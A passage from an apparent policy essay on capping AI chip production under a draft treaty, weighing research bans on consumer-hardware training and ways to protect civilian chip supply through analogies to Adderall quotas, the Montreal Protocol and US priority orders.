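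Electricity records don't help much with small sites either. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents uses about 0.1 megawatts continuously. One estimate puts the number of data centres above that size at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power. The 920 gaming cards in the example could be in a rented warehouse and would draw about half a megawatt, before counting their host computers and cooling.

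Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single analysis for the 10,000 figure. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. Informants might also help, but a thousand-card cluster needs few staff, so fewer people would know about it.

### Banning research on consumer hardware

Scher and colleagues want to ban some research because better training methods would otherwise turn any exemption for small owners into a loophole. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall at the same rate. It would equal one RTX 5090 after about three years and four months, and a PlayStation 5 Pro about a year later. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

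Two versions of the draft treaty differ on which training methods they would restrict. The 2025 paper restricts distributed training methods that could produce superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the treaty's limits. *Restricted Research*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts any training method "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". Governments would classify each restricted topic as either controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work under supervision, but nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work.

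The website's wording could affect people the exemption is meant to protect. For example, Khandelwal and colleagues looked for the fastest ways to train models on the few GPUs that academics have, including gaming cards. The researchers who trained small adapters on a phone would also be at risk. The paper's wording would probably spare both groups, because it permits research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, and neither project is aimed at superintelligence or evasion.

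The exemption for gaming cards would grow weaker every year unless the cap came with a ban on research into training models more efficiently. Under that ban, a student could own a powerful card but might not be free to study how to train models on it efficiently.

### Rationing by quota: the stimulant shortage

The United States already limits production of amphetamine, which some people need and others misuse. It is the active ingredient in Adderall and other drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each year the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets a national production quota based on estimated medical, research and export needs, plus reserve stocks, and then gives each manufacturer a share.

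In October 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a shortage of Adderall after Teva, a major manufacturer, had production delays. Prescriptions had risen during the pandemic. Other ADHD drugs became scarce as patients switched to them, and for more than two years many patients had trouble filling their prescriptions.

In August 2023 the two agencies said manufacturers had sold only about 70 percent of their quota in 2022 and could have made about a billion more doses. By their account the national quota was large enough, yet pharmacies ran out. Some manufacturers blamed the quotas themselves. Either way, a large total didn't guarantee supply, partly because one company could not simply use another's unused share. The DEA later began giving out some quotas every quarter instead of once a year, so that it could adjust them sooner.

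An input cap with reserved wafers could fail in the same way. Suppose phone makers had 40 of 70 wafers reserved but ordered only 28 because they couldn't afford memory. The other 12 would sit idle unless the regulator reassigned them. If AI firms could get them, phone makers would have a reason to exaggerate their needs and sell the surplus. The regulator could avoid this by offering unused wafers to other civilian buyers every quarter and leaving any remainder idle.

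Chips would be harder to ration than amphetamine in one respect, because a wafer can become phone processors or AI accelerators, while a gram of amphetamine does much the same thing in any pill. A reservation would therefore have to specify the product as well as the company.

### Exemptions by need: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, allowed exceptions for essential uses. Developed countries had to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1996. A government could ask to keep producing them for a particular use only if that use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and had no acceptable alternative. The government also had to show that existing stocks would not be enough. Technical experts reviewed the requests, and the treaty's members approved quantities for specific years.

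The main exemption, for asthma inhalers, worked fairly well because only a few companies filled inhalers with CFCs, the quantities were tiny compared with earlier production, and those companies were developing substitutes. The United States stopped sales of the most common CFC inhalers at the end of 2008. Patients often paid more afterward because the replacements were under patent.

The exemption for methyl bromide, a pesticide, was much larger. The ban for developed countries took effect in 2005, but members allowed American users more than a third of the 1991 level that year, after farmers argued that they had no good alternative. The exemptions shrank over the following decade, but for several years they undermined much of the ban.

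A similar test for chips would suit hospitals and weather services, which could show what they needed the chips for and why older or weaker ones would not do. Governments would also have to resist claims from large industries that every AI product was essential. An annual review would help with that, but a laboratory planning a supercomputer five years ahead would need a longer commitment.

In the 1990s, smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled because trade in recycled CFCs remained legal. Under a chip cap, sellers could similarly pass off illegally made accelerators as second-hand ones, which universities might legitimately buy. The serial numbers in the draft treaty's register would make this harder, since a used chip should already have a record there unless it came from a cluster below the 16 H100-equivalent limit.

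### Priority orders

A government can also protect civilian buyers by moving their orders to the front of the queue. Under the US Defense Production Act of 1950, a company that receives a rated order must generally accept it and fill it before ordinary orders. The company must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so the rating on an order for a medical scanner could extend to the firm that makes the scanner's chips. The act protects companies from lawsuits by customers whose orders they delay to fill rated ones. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, so American manufacturers are familiar with the procedure.

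Priority orders do not add capacity, so other customers have to wait. In late 2020 the American drug company Horizon ran short of Tepezza, a treatment for thyroid eye disease, because government-backed orders for Covid vaccines had taken Horizon's slots at a contract manufacturer. Patients went without the drug for months. Giving priority to hospital chips would do much less damage if the orders were as small as the infusion pump maker's 17 wafers a year.

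The European Union's Chips Act, in force since 2023, gives the European Commission a narrower power to make some chipmakers put orders for critical sectors first, but only after EU governments have declared a supply crisis. The power mainly covers factories that have received special status or accepted the obligation in return for public money. TSMC's planned plant in Dresden would probably be covered, but it will make older generations of chips for cars and industry, so it could not supply phone processors or scientific accelerators.

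A government's priority orders also cannot compel factories abroad. During the Nexperia dispute, European carmakers ran short of chips packaged in China, and an order to a European factory could not have restored the supply. American priority orders have the same limit for leading-edge chips, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Taiwan itself would have to give legal force to reserved civilian orders. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept the treaty's obligations without being a member, as it does with nuclear inspections.

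### How large a reserve would be

A reserve for laboratories and universities could be small. With H100-class chips, replacing the TOP500 supercomputers and supplying a million academic users would together take about 2 percent of accelerator output under a cap that halved it, though the newest designs would use far more of the allowance. A reserve of 5 percent would hold 450,000 H100-equivalents a year. If AI firms got a fifth of it through partnerships or fraud, they would gain 90,000, or 1 percent of the capped supply. A year's gaming cards hold more than 40 times as much computing power as those 90,000 H100-equivalents.

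A regulator could check a reserve of that size fairly thoroughly, because a few hundred institutions would receive most of the chips. Protecting phones, PCs and graphics cards under an input cap would be much harder. They would need more than half of the wafers in the worked example, plus matching DRAM. The regulator would have to divide that supply among thousands of products each year, and each product's maker would argue for a larger share.
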